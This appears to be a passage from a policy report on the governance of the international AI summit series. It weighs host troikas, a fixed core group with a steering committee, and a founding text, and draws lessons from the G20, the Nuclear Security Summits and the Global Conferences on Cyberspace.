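They would have found law and rights more difficult. In New Delhi, Parmelin said that Geneva would focus on the international law of AI and on rules that everyone could accept, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers did not control AI governance. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's description of Emirati aims that week mentioned faster innovation and a better quality of life, but not rights. The UAE might well have accepted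 a Swiss summit on fundamental rights but refused to continue the subject at its own.

Switzerland has since changed its emphasis. In August its government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The announcement does not mention international law or fundamental rights. The new wording is closer to the Indian summit's, but the change may have had purely domestic causes, since no official has said that India or the UAE asked for it. If the three hosts had published a joint programme, any such influence would have been visible.

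The group would also have had to work quickly, because the Swiss cabinet set the direction of its summit less than six months after the New Delhi summit. The Free Press Journal reports that in October Parmelin was still exploring how to structure cooperation with "key partners". By then the theme was set, so India and the UAE could influence the details of the Geneva summit but hardly its overall direction.

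The UAE's claim to the third seat was reasonably secure. According to PMIndia's *PM's meeting with the President of the Swiss Confederation* (2026), Modi welcomed the Swiss offer to host the next summit, "to be followed by the UAE". Parmelin had named the UAE too, so India and Switzerland, the other two members of the proposed group, had both accepted its claim in public. They would still have had to settle the UAE's claim to co-chair the Geneva summit, because a co-chair shares responsibility for a summit, while the next host in a troika mainly advises and learns.

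If another government had competed to host the 2028 summit, India and Switzerland would have had to either invite one of the rivals to join them or leave the third seat empty. Inviting one of them would in effect have picked the next host, and no one had given India and Switzerland that power. If they had left the seat empty, the handover to Geneva would hardly have suffered, but nobody could have accepted commitments for 2028, and the eventual host would have missed the Indian briefing.

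### Cheap to start, narrow in membership

A troika would need only a few flights and some officials' time, which would cost very little compared with the main event in Geneva, which the Swiss government expects to cost about six million francs. No parliament would have to approve a treaty, and the three governments would not have to choose between the OECD and the United Nations to employ new staff. They could stop meeting if the arrangement failed.

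Hosts also have some reason to cooperate, because each serves in turn as next, present and past host. A government that ignores its predecessor's work sets an example that its successor may follow. This incentive is mild and works best on governments that care what happens to their summit's work after the summit ends.

A troika could also help outside groups by giving campaigners three governments to approach. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* asks for clarity about how governments will choose future hosts and how they can coordinate agendas. A troika could answer questions about coordination, but it could not explain how hosts were chosen unless governments first agreed on a method.

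The main objection is that three governments would make decisions for more than 90. Neither the United States nor China has hosted a summit, so neither would have sat on any troika so far. Dennis and colleagues consider both countries' participation essential. The memo's preference for neutral venues is meant to keep both attending, but it would also tend to keep them off the troika. This hardly matters while the group only passes on contacts and papers, but if it controls invitations or the agenda, it will need the support of both governments even though neither has a seat.

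A troika would also require each host to work with the hosts before and after it, whether or not they suit its plans. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 55 written submissions on the Geneva summit. The partners it lists for Switzerland include Canada, Singapore, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but not India or the UAE, which would be the other members of its troika. Participants also advised Switzerland to form different coalitions for different issues. A troika would not prevent this, but the same officials would have to find time for both.

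The previous host could also cause delays, since its summit is over and it has little to lose if the next one runs late. If all three hosts had to agree, a previous host that disliked its successor's plans could hold up the guest list just by replying slowly. Giving the previous host a right to be consulted but no veto would solve this, though it would also make that host easier to ignore.

Even a troika that worked well would soon lose its members' experience of earlier summits. The group for Geneva would include none of the governments that organised Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris, so no member would have collected the companies' safety commitments in Seoul. India would leave after Geneva, and the group would lose the most obvious defender of the results of India's working groups. Individual officials might leave sooner, since a government can keep its seat for four years while sending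 a different person every year. A small secretariat could at least keep the files after a government had left.

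## The proposal for a fixed membership, a steering committee and a founding text

The most demanding part of the plan that Velasco and colleagues propose in the Oxford memo is a fixed core group of leading AI countries, with the United States and China as permanent members. A group of past, present and next hosts would so far have left out both countries. The core group would meet every year, choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI through a steering committee, while the host ran the rest of the summit.

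### Two tracks with different members

The memo proposes splitting each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, the core countries would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national regulations. The memo defines advanced AI as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most powerful systems. If a summit produced a political declaration, most of the negotiating effort would go into this track.

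Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society more broadly. The host would set this agenda and invite a larger group of countries, and the steering committee could also propose countries to invite.

Ministers and experts from the core countries would also meet between summits to review technical progress, discuss an interim edition of the international science report and prepare for the next summit. Velasco and colleagues see a danger that these meetings would create a two-tier system, although the plan depends on having one.

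The smaller leaders' meetings within the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits are a precedent, but attending them gave governments no say over later hosts or agendas. The memo would add that say. In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks, arguing that growing public participation should not displace sustained work on the most advanced AI.

Some subjects would fit neither track well. At the Global Network Initiative's online workshop in May 2026, participants from several regions wanted the Geneva summit to deal with biometric surveillance, data taken from communities without their consent, and the energy and water that data centres use. Police can run facial recognition on ordinary software, so biometric surveillance would not belong in Track 1. It is also a harm, and Track 2 is mainly about opportunities. The memo acknowledges that its focus might create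 artificial divisions, but argues that advanced AI is unusual enough to justify its own track.

### What the summits are for

How much sense this division makes depends on the purpose of the summits. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the series needed a clear niche. Heads of government and company chiefs already could not attend all of the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN meetings. Meanwhile, the summits had broadened from the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park to safety, innovation and inclusion in Seoul and five broad themes in Paris.

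Velasco expected this breadth to drive away the most senior participants, make discussions shallower and leave later hosts with too many old declarations to build on. She proposed a forum that would give companies and civil society a substantial role, focus mainly on advanced AI and stay close to the work of national AI safety institutes. Governments had announced the first of these institutes just before the Bletchley Park summit, and in Seoul they announced plans for an international network. She thought the summits could help the institutes agree on a research agenda, share data and develop common tests.

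Her forecast about attendance has not come true. The New Delhi summit was also broad, yet heads of state and chief executives came, and more governments signed its declaration than had signed in Paris. Her forecast about depth looks more accurate. Hickok and colleagues, who do not want to narrow the agenda to advanced AI, complain that the summits often resemble trade shows more than meetings about governance. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration because the institute found it too vague.

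The case for specialising is stronger now that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has begun. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither country would be in the core group, but both now have a forum for general questions about AI. The memo relied on a similar division of labour when it argued that poorer countries already took part in global institutions with a broader remit.

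But the UN could also take over part of the niche. The safety institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* counts it among the most tangible results of the summits and recommends linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI. If the institutes came to work mainly with that panel, they would need the summits less.

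A different purpose would require different members. If the summits exist mainly to spread access to AI, as many participants in New Delhi hoped, the governments with the most at stake are those without large AI companies or much computing power, and a core group of AI producers would be the wrong group to set priorities. Governments would therefore have to agree on the summits' purpose before they could judge any list of members.

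### Four ways to decide who attends

The memo compares four ways of selecting participants:

| Model | Who attends | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's choice | Countries the host invites, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Quick; the guest list can suit the agenda | Attendance varies; invitations may look like favouritism |
| Fixed members | A set group that meets agreed criteria | Continuity; focused talks; outsiders know how to qualify | A few powers may dominate; fair criteria are hard to agree on |
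| Core plus guests | Permanent members and countries the host invites | Stability with some flexibility; more perspectives | Friction between members and guests |
| Open to all | Every country, perhaps with rules on regional balance | Broad legitimacy; the widest range of views | Slow decisions; weak results; a sprawling agenda |

The two-track design is a variant of "core plus guests". In the usual version, guests join the members' discussions. Brookings reports, for example, that when France chaired the G7 in 2026, it involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the talks on AI. In the memo's version, most guests would attend a separate part of the summit on a different subject. That would reduce friction, because members would seldom negotiate with guests. But Kenya, which could speak about AI risks at the G7, might be able to speak only about AI's benefits at the AI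 summit.

Velasco and colleagues expect a smaller group to reach agreement more easily. The summits' record only partly supports this. All 28 invited participants signed at Bletchley Park, which fits the theory. In Paris, however, the United States and Britain refused to sign, while China and India signed, and all four are on the memo's list of possible core members. A year later the United States and China both signed in New Delhi. A core group that included these countries would still have faced the Paris disagreement and would have found it no easier to resolve.

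A smaller membership may help more with detailed work, such as comparing how governments test AI models, than with declarations. Sixteen governments could make that comparison in an afternoon, but with ninety, opening statements would take up all of that time.

### Sixteen possible members

The memo suggests that Track 1 might include Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

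Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park, including the fifteen other proposed members. The remaining thirteen would lose their place in the discussion of advanced AI: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. They include every African and Latin American country that attended. The European Union and five of its member states would hold six of the sixteen seats.

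Velasco and colleagues offer four criteria for membership: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over developers of the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts, and its existing or developing regulation. They join these with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a member must meet all four or only one. They also do not show how any country scores on the criteria.

The answer would change the list a great deal. According to the memo, only a handful of companies and labs lead in advanced AI, so a strict test of jurisdiction over them would leave a few governments, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. Seats for Spain and Italy would be hard to justify. If a developing regulatory framework were enough, countries would qualify easily. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop named Brazil, Kenya and South Korea as countries with instructive new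 approaches to regulation, but only South Korea is on the list.

Kenya has another strong claim. When the memo appeared, nine countries and the EU's AI Office belonged to the network of safety institutes, and Kenya is the only one of those countries missing from the list. The omission is hard to explain if the summits are supposed to work closely with the institutes, as Velasco recommends in her article.

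Earlier, the same chapter mentions "the need for geographical diversity" as a factor in choosing participants, but this is not among the four criteria used to select the sixteen names. Adding it would probably bring in at least one African and one Latin American country. Someone would then have to choose between Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all attended the Bletchley Park summit, and the two left out would have a fair complaint.

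Any other membership criterion would produce similar cases. The memo tentatively suggests a threshold based on computing power, which would be easy to measure but would favour countries that host foreign companies' data centres over those with more expertise. A test based on chip production would favour Taiwan, which China would almost certainly refuse to accept as a member. Periodic review, which the memo recommends, would let new countries in, but it would also require the group to remove weaker members, who would presumably have a vote on the decision.

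Better criteria would therefore correct the most obvious gaps, but disputes over borderline cases would continue. Better criteria also would not reliably open hosting to countries such as Switzerland, which could not have bid for 2027 under the memo's rules. Switzerland could reasonably claim a seat for its concentration of experts, given its strong technical universities. But the next suitable host might have no such claim, because whether a country is acceptable to both Washington and Beijing has little to do with the size of its AI industry.

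The January 2025 guest post on the OECD site names seven possible hosts, four of which (Kenya, Brazil, Switzerland and Belgium) are missing from the memo's list. The post proposes judging a host by its commitment to AI governance, record in international forums, diplomatic neutrality and conference facilities. Membership of the safety institutes' network would be an advantage but not a requirement.

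The simplest repair would be to separate hosting from membership. Any participating government could bid to host, and the core group could still vote. The proposal gives some reason to prefer experienced hosts, since it attributes part of the early success to British and South Korean expertise in advanced AI. But a host without that expertise could leave the substance of Track 1 to the core members, who would be running it anyway.

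### Would AI companies be members?

Velasco and colleagues want leading AI companies in Track 1. One chapter of their memo describes the companies as observers, but the final table of recommendations has them join the core countries for "in-depth discussions and decision-making on advanced AI governance".

The difference matters because Track 1 members would make up the steering committee and choose the hosts. A company with full membership might vote on where the summit was held and whether its own safety promises were on the agenda, while an observer could explain its systems and make new promises but would have no control over the location or the agenda.

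The proposal gives good reasons for involving companies. They build the systems, know most about them, and are more likely to carry out an agreement they helped to shape. According to the proposal, leaving them out would strengthen the role of governments but somewhat lower the technical quality of the discussion. But companies made their commitments in Seoul without any formal membership, so observer status would probably bring most of the benefit.

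Civil society would have no comparable place in the core track. In her own article, Velasco suggested a larger role for outsiders, with different kinds of participants equally represented on joint planning committees and working groups. Governments would still make the final decision, but researchers and campaigners would be involved from the first draft of an agenda.

### A standing committee and a roadmap

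The steering committee would write a roadmap for several summits and update it regularly with advice from experts. If it had existed after Seoul and had reserved time at each of the next three summits to review the companies' safety commitments, France could still have made public interest AI its main theme, and India could still have focused on access and languages. Neither host could have dropped the review without breaking an agreement it had helped to make, whereas a small secretariat could only have recorded that the review was dropped.

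It is unclear how firmly the roadmap would bind a host. Hosts would still make the final decision on their summit's results, so a reluctant host could hold the required session and then leave its conclusions out of the final documents. The other members could cite the roadmap in objecting, which they cannot do now, but they could not overrule the host.

The memo does not specify how the committee would make decisions. If it needed unanimity, the United States or China could block any subject that embarrassed its own companies. Under a simple majority, the European Union and its five listed member states would have six of the nine votes needed, which neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to accept. A workable rule might let any large group of members put a subject on the agenda but require consensus for any summit statement about it.

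Velasco and colleagues themselves acknowledge that members with different interests might fail to agree, that a particular group might capture the committee, and that fair representation of regions and sectors would be difficult. They also warn that a committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members are there only for show. They add that the Global Partnership on AI used a similar arrangement in the past.

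Some of these objections apply to a committee that the memo describes but does not recommend. Its comparison of options defines a steering committee as an international group of governments and other participants, but it recommends a committee of Track 1 members. A committee of governments would include no outsiders, so the objection about token outsiders would not apply. The danger of capture would remain, especially if the companies were full members and campaigners had no seat. Deadlock is the most serious objection to the recommended version, because that committee would bring together the governments with the most to lose from an unwelcome agenda.

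### The committee that prepared the Paris summit

The French organisers set up a broad steering committee, but for one summit only. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions some 30 countries and international institutions as members, while the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives some 40, together with representatives of universities, companies and civil society. The committee may have grown, or officials may have counted differently.

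Accounts of its powers differ too. According to the press kit, the committee met five times and gave "high-level guidelines" to five working groups, which prepared the summit's results. In November 2024, however, France told its EU partners only that Bouverot, the summit envoy, "regularly updates" the committee, according to the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says more strongly that the steering committee and working groups, in which Australia took part, led the summit outcomes.

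Everyone involved had some reason to describe the committee favourably. The French government wanted the summit to look inclusive, and the Australian government wanted to look influential. Most plausibly, the committee heard reports, commented on them and gave general advice. None of these accounts mentions a vote or a veto. The organisers could move AI safety panels off the official programme at the last minute, which suggests that the committee had little control over it.

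Much of the detailed work took place in the working groups, which had more than 700 participants in all. The group on global governance met for seven months and had members from 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. Its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, one Indian and one French, explain in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it looked for points of consensus and mapped the fields that AI governance has to cover, partly to help later work at the UN. Many governments and outside groups were evidently able to work together for months, but their task did not require them to settle who would do what.

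The committee did not continue after Paris, although India, the next host, had belonged to it and to all five working groups. Hickok and colleagues judge that the committee and working groups in Paris had "variable impact" and note that access to the main summit was restricted. In their view, the later summits gave civil society more chances to speak but no share in setting the agenda.

Several organisations want to repeat the French arrangement but give outsiders more influence. The guest post on the OECD site recommends that preparation for each summit begin with a committee of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, which would set the scope, agenda and intended results rather than just general guidelines. The Global Network Initiative's brief asks for organised ways, such as steering committees, for outside groups to contribute to the agenda and the drafting of results.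 At its May workshop, the North American group asked whether Switzerland could give civil society a formal role in setting the agenda and show how contributions affected decisions.

How members get their seats would matter as much as their powers. A host that picks friendly organisations can claim broad support while hearing little criticism. Just before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, warned about opaque selection and the use of civil society for show. It called for open and public procedures to choose civil society members of expert groups. A published call for applications would be a modest start, and any host could issue one without asking other governments.

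Even a stronger version of the Paris committee would do little for continuity if each host appointed a new one. The memo's committee would last from summit to summit but would exclude civil society. Governments could combine the two by reserving a few seats on a standing committee for outside groups, which would serve fixed terms and could propose subjects. Governments would still have to decide whether those groups could vote, and one that dislikes criticism at home would have little reason to agree to this arrangement.

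### A founding text

No one appears to have proposed a document called a founding charter for the series. The nearest idea is the memo's call for an explicitly agreed mandate, meaning the authority of the summits to deal with certain subjects. The guest post on the OECD site suggests, in half a sentence, a "manifesto" on scope and objectives. Velasco proposes a strategic framework that would set themes and goals for the next three to five years and change little in most years. It comes closest to a charter in content, but it would mainly guide organisers and might not define members or voting rules.

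A charter in this sense differs from the charters and declarations that a summit issues. Those may commit their signatories to share computing power or test their models, but they do not determine whom the next host invites.

Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that a clear scope helps international cooperation. The comparison is useful, but it makes the scope of their own memo look clearer than it is. The protocol applies to chemicals that its parties can list by name, whereas the memo defines advanced AI by comparison with the most powerful systems "today". If that means January 2025, when the memo appeared, many models now qualify. If it means the time of each summit, only a few do, and the countries that have them may change from year to year. A founding text would have to choose one meaning and name someone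 to apply it.

The founding text would also have to settle the questions that the memo leaves open. Governments would need to agree on how a country joins or leaves the core group, how the steering committee votes, whether non-members can host, what status companies and civil society have, and whether a host may drop a subject from the roadmap. The text could also set the expected level of attendance. The memo notes that some countries send heads of state and others junior officials, which can cause tension, while the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC have clearer expectations.

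The founding text could be a page or two attached to a summit declaration, stating the purpose and basic rules of the series and setting a date for reviewing them. Governments could still ignore it, but they would have to do so openly.

The harder question is who would adopt the founding text. If the countries that signed in New Delhi had to approve it, more than seventy of them would be voting to give sixteen participants powers they would not have themselves. Few would do so without something in return, such as regional seats or an equal right to host. The sixteen could instead adopt the text on their own and declare themselves the core group. That would be quicker, but other governments would not be bound by rules they had never accepted, and a host outside the group could decline to set aside a day for it.

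A willing host could avoid the problem for a while by arranging a meeting of the leading AI countries within its own summit, as Britain did at Bletchley Park. If the same governments found the meeting useful and came back the next year, they could write down their rules later. Until they did, each new host could cancel the meeting or change the guest list.

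## How three other summit series dealt with the same choice

Governments have run other summit series without a charter or permanent staff. In the G20, they argued for years about whether to change that, considered a secretariat in 2010 and 2011, and settled for a host troika. The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits chose to end them after four meetings. The Global Conferences on Cyberspace stopped after five, though a specialised body that grew out of them still operates.

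### The French proposal for a G20 secretariat

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors from 19 countries and the European Union. Its leaders first met in November 2008, when President George W. Bush invited them to Washington during the financial crisis. Like the AI summits, the group has no founding charter and no permanent secretariat. Hajnal explains in *The G20* that the country holding the yearly presidency forms a secretariat for its term.

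When G20 leaders began holding summits, finance officials already had a troika, created in 2002 so that each chair could draw on the previous chair's experience. But the first leaders' summits did not follow its rotation, and the United States hosted two of the first three.

French officials wanted firmer arrangements for the G20. In *Question écrite n° 63851*, Balkany, a member of parliament, asked the French government about remarks that President Nicolas Sarkozy's diplomatic adviser had made at a conference in 2009. The adviser thought the G20 had succeeded because the banking collapse had frightened everyone, and that it now needed operating rules. He mentioned a permanent secretariat as one possibility. His reasoning was sound, because fear had made governments cooperate without formal arrangements and that fear was already fading.

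Sarkozy took up the idea himself on 25 August 2010, in his opening speech to the *XVIIIème conférence des ambassadeurs*, a yearly gathering of French ambassadors. He proposed a secretariat to oversee the implementation of important decisions, according to DPA's *Sarkozy proposes G20 secretariat*. He also said he wanted the G20 to do more work on development and climate change. Both proposals gave governments that preferred a small group with a short agenda reason to be wary.

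South Korea, which was about to host the next summit, had a different reason to support a secretariat. A permanent G20 would give it a permanent seat among the leading powers. A month after Sarkozy's speech, Sakong Il, who chaired the Korean president's committee for the summit, called for a permanent institution with a fixed office. According to Cho (2010), in *Seoul wants G20 secretariat in Seoul*, he hoped the institution could take over at least some of the duties of the G8, a group of rich countries and Russia that did not include Korea.

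Australia, Brazil and Russia also endorsed a secretariat at various times, according to Dobson (2024) in *The G20 and its position within global governance*. The supporters included rich and poor countries from several continents, and two of them, France and Korea, argued for a secretariat while holding the presidency.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

Support for a G20 secretariat is easier to trace than opposition, because a government that dislikes a proposal can often let it drop. Observer Research Foundation's *Doesn't G20 need a Secretariat?* (2013), a commentary from an Indian think tank, names only one opponent, the United States. American officials and some others wanted the G20 to keep a narrow agenda and avoid heavy bureaucracy so that it could respond quickly in a crisis.

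Recent experience supported this argument. The G20, which had no secretariat, had agreed on large rescue measures within months of its first summit. But the speed with which frightened leaders acted in 2009 is little help in deciding who should check, in a quiet year, whether governments have done what they promised.

The commentary also objects that a permanent staff could weaken governments' sense of responsibility. If the staff drafted the agenda, governments might put less effort into it and feel less bound by the results. The commentary also points to a practical dispute over where to put the office, since Canada, South Korea and France had all expressed interest in hosting it. Canada's interest is surprising, because its government had been lukewarm about the G20 and feared that it would weaken the G8. Perhaps Canada wanted some influence over an institution it could no longer prevent.

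China's position is less clear. The Observer Research Foundation lists it among the countries pressing for a secretariat, while Dobson calls it ambivalent, willing to accept an office that helped hosts with logistics as long as it had no influence over the group's strategic direction. Dobson's account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but both could be true, since a diplomat who favoured a purely administrative office might well have told people that China favoured a secretariat.

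The supporters all used the word "secretariat", which hid their disagreement about what it should do. Sarkozy wanted an office that would oversee the implementation of decisions, which implies some power to embarrass governments. The Chinese version would have arranged meetings and kept records. The same confusion could easily arise with the AI summits, where proposals for an office also range from record-keeping to judging whether promises have been kept.

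The Observer Research Foundation notes that a secretariat would reduce the presidency's discretion over the agenda, and counts this as an advantage. This was also an objection to having one, though few governments had reason to voice it. Almost every G20 member expected to hold the presidency one day, so even a government that resented another host's freedom would have wanted the same freedom when its turn came.

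### Cameron's compromise

Sarkozy asked the British prime minister, David Cameron, to examine the question. Cameron's task included studying plans for a permanent secretariat, according to Capital FM's *Sarkozy wants Britain, Germany, Russia to set G20 agenda*. He delivered his report to the Cannes summit in November 2011.

Cameron, in *Governance for growth* (2011), argued that informality was the G20's greatest strength. During the crisis, leaders had turned to an informal group rather than existing formal institutions because it let them seek agreement without binding rules or long-established divisions between North and South. He described a range of ways to give the group more capacity, the most extensive being a permanent secretariat that developed policy. He wrote that creating one at that point could look like "an over-reaction to the G20's needs", and that members would no longer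 steer the group themselves.

He proposed instead that the G20 formalise its troika and support it with a small secretariat, possibly staffed by officials on loan from member countries. The country holding the presidency would host and chair the secretariat. Its staff would keep in contact with governments and organisations outside the group, and check that work inherited from earlier presidencies was progressing.

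Cameron's proposed office resembles the hybrid secretariat in the Oxford memo but is somewhat weaker, because it could have moved every year and would have worked as part of the host's own team. Cameron left open how long officials would stay on loan. If they had gone home whenever the office moved, little would have carried over to the next host.

Cameron also listed working practices that needed no staff. The troika would meet four times a year: early in each presidency, after the first quarter, around the middle of the year, and soon after the summit. A host could set up task forces for its own priorities, but they would disband when its term ended, and any working group meant to last longer would need every member's consent. Each presidency would publish a short factsheet on progress against past commitments. The host would write it "on its own authority", so other members could not block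 an awkward finding, but the host would not have to include one.

The leaders accepted a good part of this at Cannes, as their final declaration, published by the G20 (2011), makes clear:

| What Cameron recommended | What the leaders decided at Cannes |
|---|---|
| Keep the G20 informal and led by its leaders | Agreed |
| Declare the group's role and purpose publicly | A paragraph calling it the main forum for economic cooperation and part of a wider system of governance |
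| Formalise the troika | Agreed; the three presidencies would steer the work "in consultation with its members" |
| Create a small secretariat of officials on loan | No mention in the section on governance |
| Agree on common working practices | Passed to the sherpas, to develop under the Mexican presidency |
| Deal more consistently with outsiders | Agreed in principle, with proposals due at the next meeting |

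The leaders also chose Mexico to host in 2012, Russia in 2013, Australia in 2014 and Turkey in 2015. After that, the presidency would pass between regional groups of members, starting with an Asian group of China, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea.

They did not explain why they left out the secretariat. Cameron's version avoided most of the usual difficulties because it needed no treaty, no permanent building and hardly any new money, and it settled the dispute over location by moving with the presidency. Cost can therefore hardly have been the main reason that even governments with a fixed membership did not accept it. More probably, some of them opposed a standing staff in principle or thought a formal troika would be enough.

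The Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American think tank, suggested that the formal troika might be a step towards a permanent secretariat under another name. That has not happened. Hajnal (2019) found that some members revive the idea from time to time but that leaders have never reached consensus on it.

Researchers and former politicians have kept proposing more modest arrangements that governments might accept, but governments have still not agreed to one. Hajnal describes a "non-secretariat" that Barry Carin and three colleagues put forward in 2010, in which the sherpas of the three troika countries would run a team of senior officials released for three years. According to GlobalCapital, a think tank whose members included Gordon Brown, Paul Martin and Gerhard Schröder, all former G20 leaders, rejected a secretariat outright and preferred a permanent team of sherpas, on loan from each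 G20 member, that would work with the troika. More recently, Scheler and Dobson, in *Joining forces*, asked for a "light-touch" secretariat to coordinate governments with business and civil society groups.

### What a formal troika changed

The G20 troika probably made handovers easier. Australia, which held the presidency in 2014, exchanged staff and information with its successor, Turkey, and did not need a secretariat to do so. Easing handovers is also the most useful thing a troika can do for the AI summits.

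The troika did much less to hold the agenda steady. Australia concentrated its summit on economic growth at the expense of climate change. A year later, Turkey wanted a broad programme that included climate, development, terrorism and the war in Syria. The two governments sat on the same troika and exchanged officials, but each set its own agenda. In 2015 two German researchers, whom Hajnal cites, called for a stronger troika that would let three successive presidencies shape the agenda together, which suggests that the arrangement made at Cannes had not achieved this.

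It also did not settle the guest list. The G20 eventually agreed that a host could invite up to five guests, by consensus among the members, but hosts have often given these places to countries in their own region. Switzerland lobbied for years for an invitation, citing the size of its economy and its financial sector. It received one for the 2020 summit from Saudi Arabia, with which it was on relatively good terms, but the next two hosts, Italy and Indonesia, did not invite it. Switzerland, which depended on other hosts for a place at the G20, now decides whom to invite to the AI summit in Geneva.

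The G20 troika faced a harder test in November 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa to its 2026 G20 summit. As the outgoing chair, South Africa should have been the troika's senior member. Three governments can coordinate as long as they want to, but a formal troika gives the previous host no way to enforce its place.

### Borrowed staff

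The G20 managed without a secretariat largely because other organisations did the work of one. In the Cannes declaration, for example, the leaders renewed their promise not to introduce new trade barriers, and asked the World Trade Organization, the OECD and the UN's trade and development body to monitor the situation and publish a report every six months. These organisations already had their own economists, and tracked the commitment at no visible cost to the host.

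Dobson describes a clear division of labour in which the OECD supplies the G20 with expertise and working capacity on subjects such as energy subsidies, employment and corruption. At the 2009 Pittsburgh summit, G20 leaders gave the International Monetary Fund a similar role in comparing national economic policies. The organisations benefited too, and the OECD recovered some of the relevance it had been losing as other economies grew.

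The Observer Research Foundation questions whether the IMF, which serves nearly every country, should spend so much time on the needs of twenty. Cameron had a related worry and recommended that the G20 commission such work openly, so that each organisation's own members could consider the request.

The AI summits could borrow staff in the same way, and China's absence from the OECD may be less of an obstacle than it seems. China, a G20 member, joined in the Cannes declaration that gave the OECD a monitoring role. It may have helped that the OECD shared the task with two bodies that China belongs to, and that the leaders had defined the task themselves. China might accept an OECD team that reported on company safety promises jointly with a UN agency, even if it would not accept an OECD secretariat for the whole series.

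The difficulty is deciding who would make the request. The G20 can give the OECD a task because it has a fixed list of members who agree on a text. The signatories of an AI summit declaration can change from one summit to the next. A request from the Geneva summit would carry the authority of Switzerland and the other governments that signed, which might be enough for a report or two.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

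Barack Obama proposed the first Nuclear Security Summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. He wanted governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years to keep it from terrorists. Forty-seven countries attended the summit in Washington in April 2010 and agreed on a communiqué and a work plan, neither legally binding. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

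The series had no secretariat. Sherpas and their deputies met several times before each summit to negotiate the texts, and the host organised the event. The subject was narrow and the list of invited countries changed little, which let many governments keep the same small group of officials on the work. Keeping the same officials probably did more for continuity than any handover file would have.

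Each government also brought its own promises to the summits, such as giving up its stock of highly enriched uranium, and groups of governments made joint promises that diplomats called "gift baskets". At the next summit they reported what they had done. A president or prime minister with nothing to report would have been embarrassed in front of some fifty others. The method worked because many of the promises were concrete enough to check, such as whether the uranium had left the country. Companies' promises on AI safety are seldom so easy to check.

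The organisers never meant the nuclear security summits to be permanent. Leaders could not keep meeting for ever on one technical subject, and the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already worked on nuclear security. In 2016 the participants announced that the summits were ending in that format and adopted action plans for five existing bodies: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, and two looser partnerships, one against nuclear terrorism and one against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. About forty governments also set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose senior officials meet every year, usually around the IAEA's general conference, to maintain work on the summits' commitments. Governments that never attended a summit can also join the group.

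Russia stayed away from the last summit. It had announced in 2014 that it would not take part in the preparations, and objected that a limited group of countries was writing guidelines for organisations with a much wider membership. The objection was reasonable, though it may have been partly a pretext, since Russia's relations with the West had collapsed that year over Crimea. Governments outside the Oxford memo's proposed core group could make the same objection to any rules the group wrote on advanced AI.

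The handover has had mixed results. The IAEA has continued to hold ministerial conferences on nuclear security, and the contact group has kept the officials' network going. But one of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia co-chaired, suspended its activities after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Handing an action plan to an organisation therefore works only while that organisation keeps operating. No later meeting has brought heads of government together on nuclear security, so the subject has lost their attention.

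The planned ending has some appeal as a model for the AI summits, because a government that would refuse to pay for a permanent office might agree to two more summits and a written list of who takes over which task. The list would be harder to draw up than it was in 2016, because the IAEA had by then existed for almost sixty years, with nearly universal membership and a large technical staff, and AI has no equivalent body. The UN's Global Dialogue is new, China is not a member of the OECD, and the network of safety institutes is small.

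### The Global Conferences on Cyberspace

The cyberspace conferences are the closest parallel to the AI summits in how they started. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, held the first in London in November 2011 to discuss how governments should behave online, how to fight cybercrime and how to keep the internet open. Companies and civil society groups took part alongside governments. Hungary and South Korea offered to host the next two conferences. The Bletchley Park summit twelve years later also ended with its next two hosts already in place.

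| Conference | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|
| London, November 2011 | – |
| Budapest, October 2012 | 11 |
| Seoul, October 2013 | 12 |
| The Hague, April 2015 | 18 |
| New Delhi, November 2017 | 31 |

No government held a sixth summit. None appears to have announced that the series was over or explained why, so the reasons can only be inferred. The growing gaps between summits suggest that hosts were becoming harder to find or were in less of a hurry. The series had no secretariat to look for a new host, no list of members who might have felt responsible for continuing it, and no rule requiring another summit.

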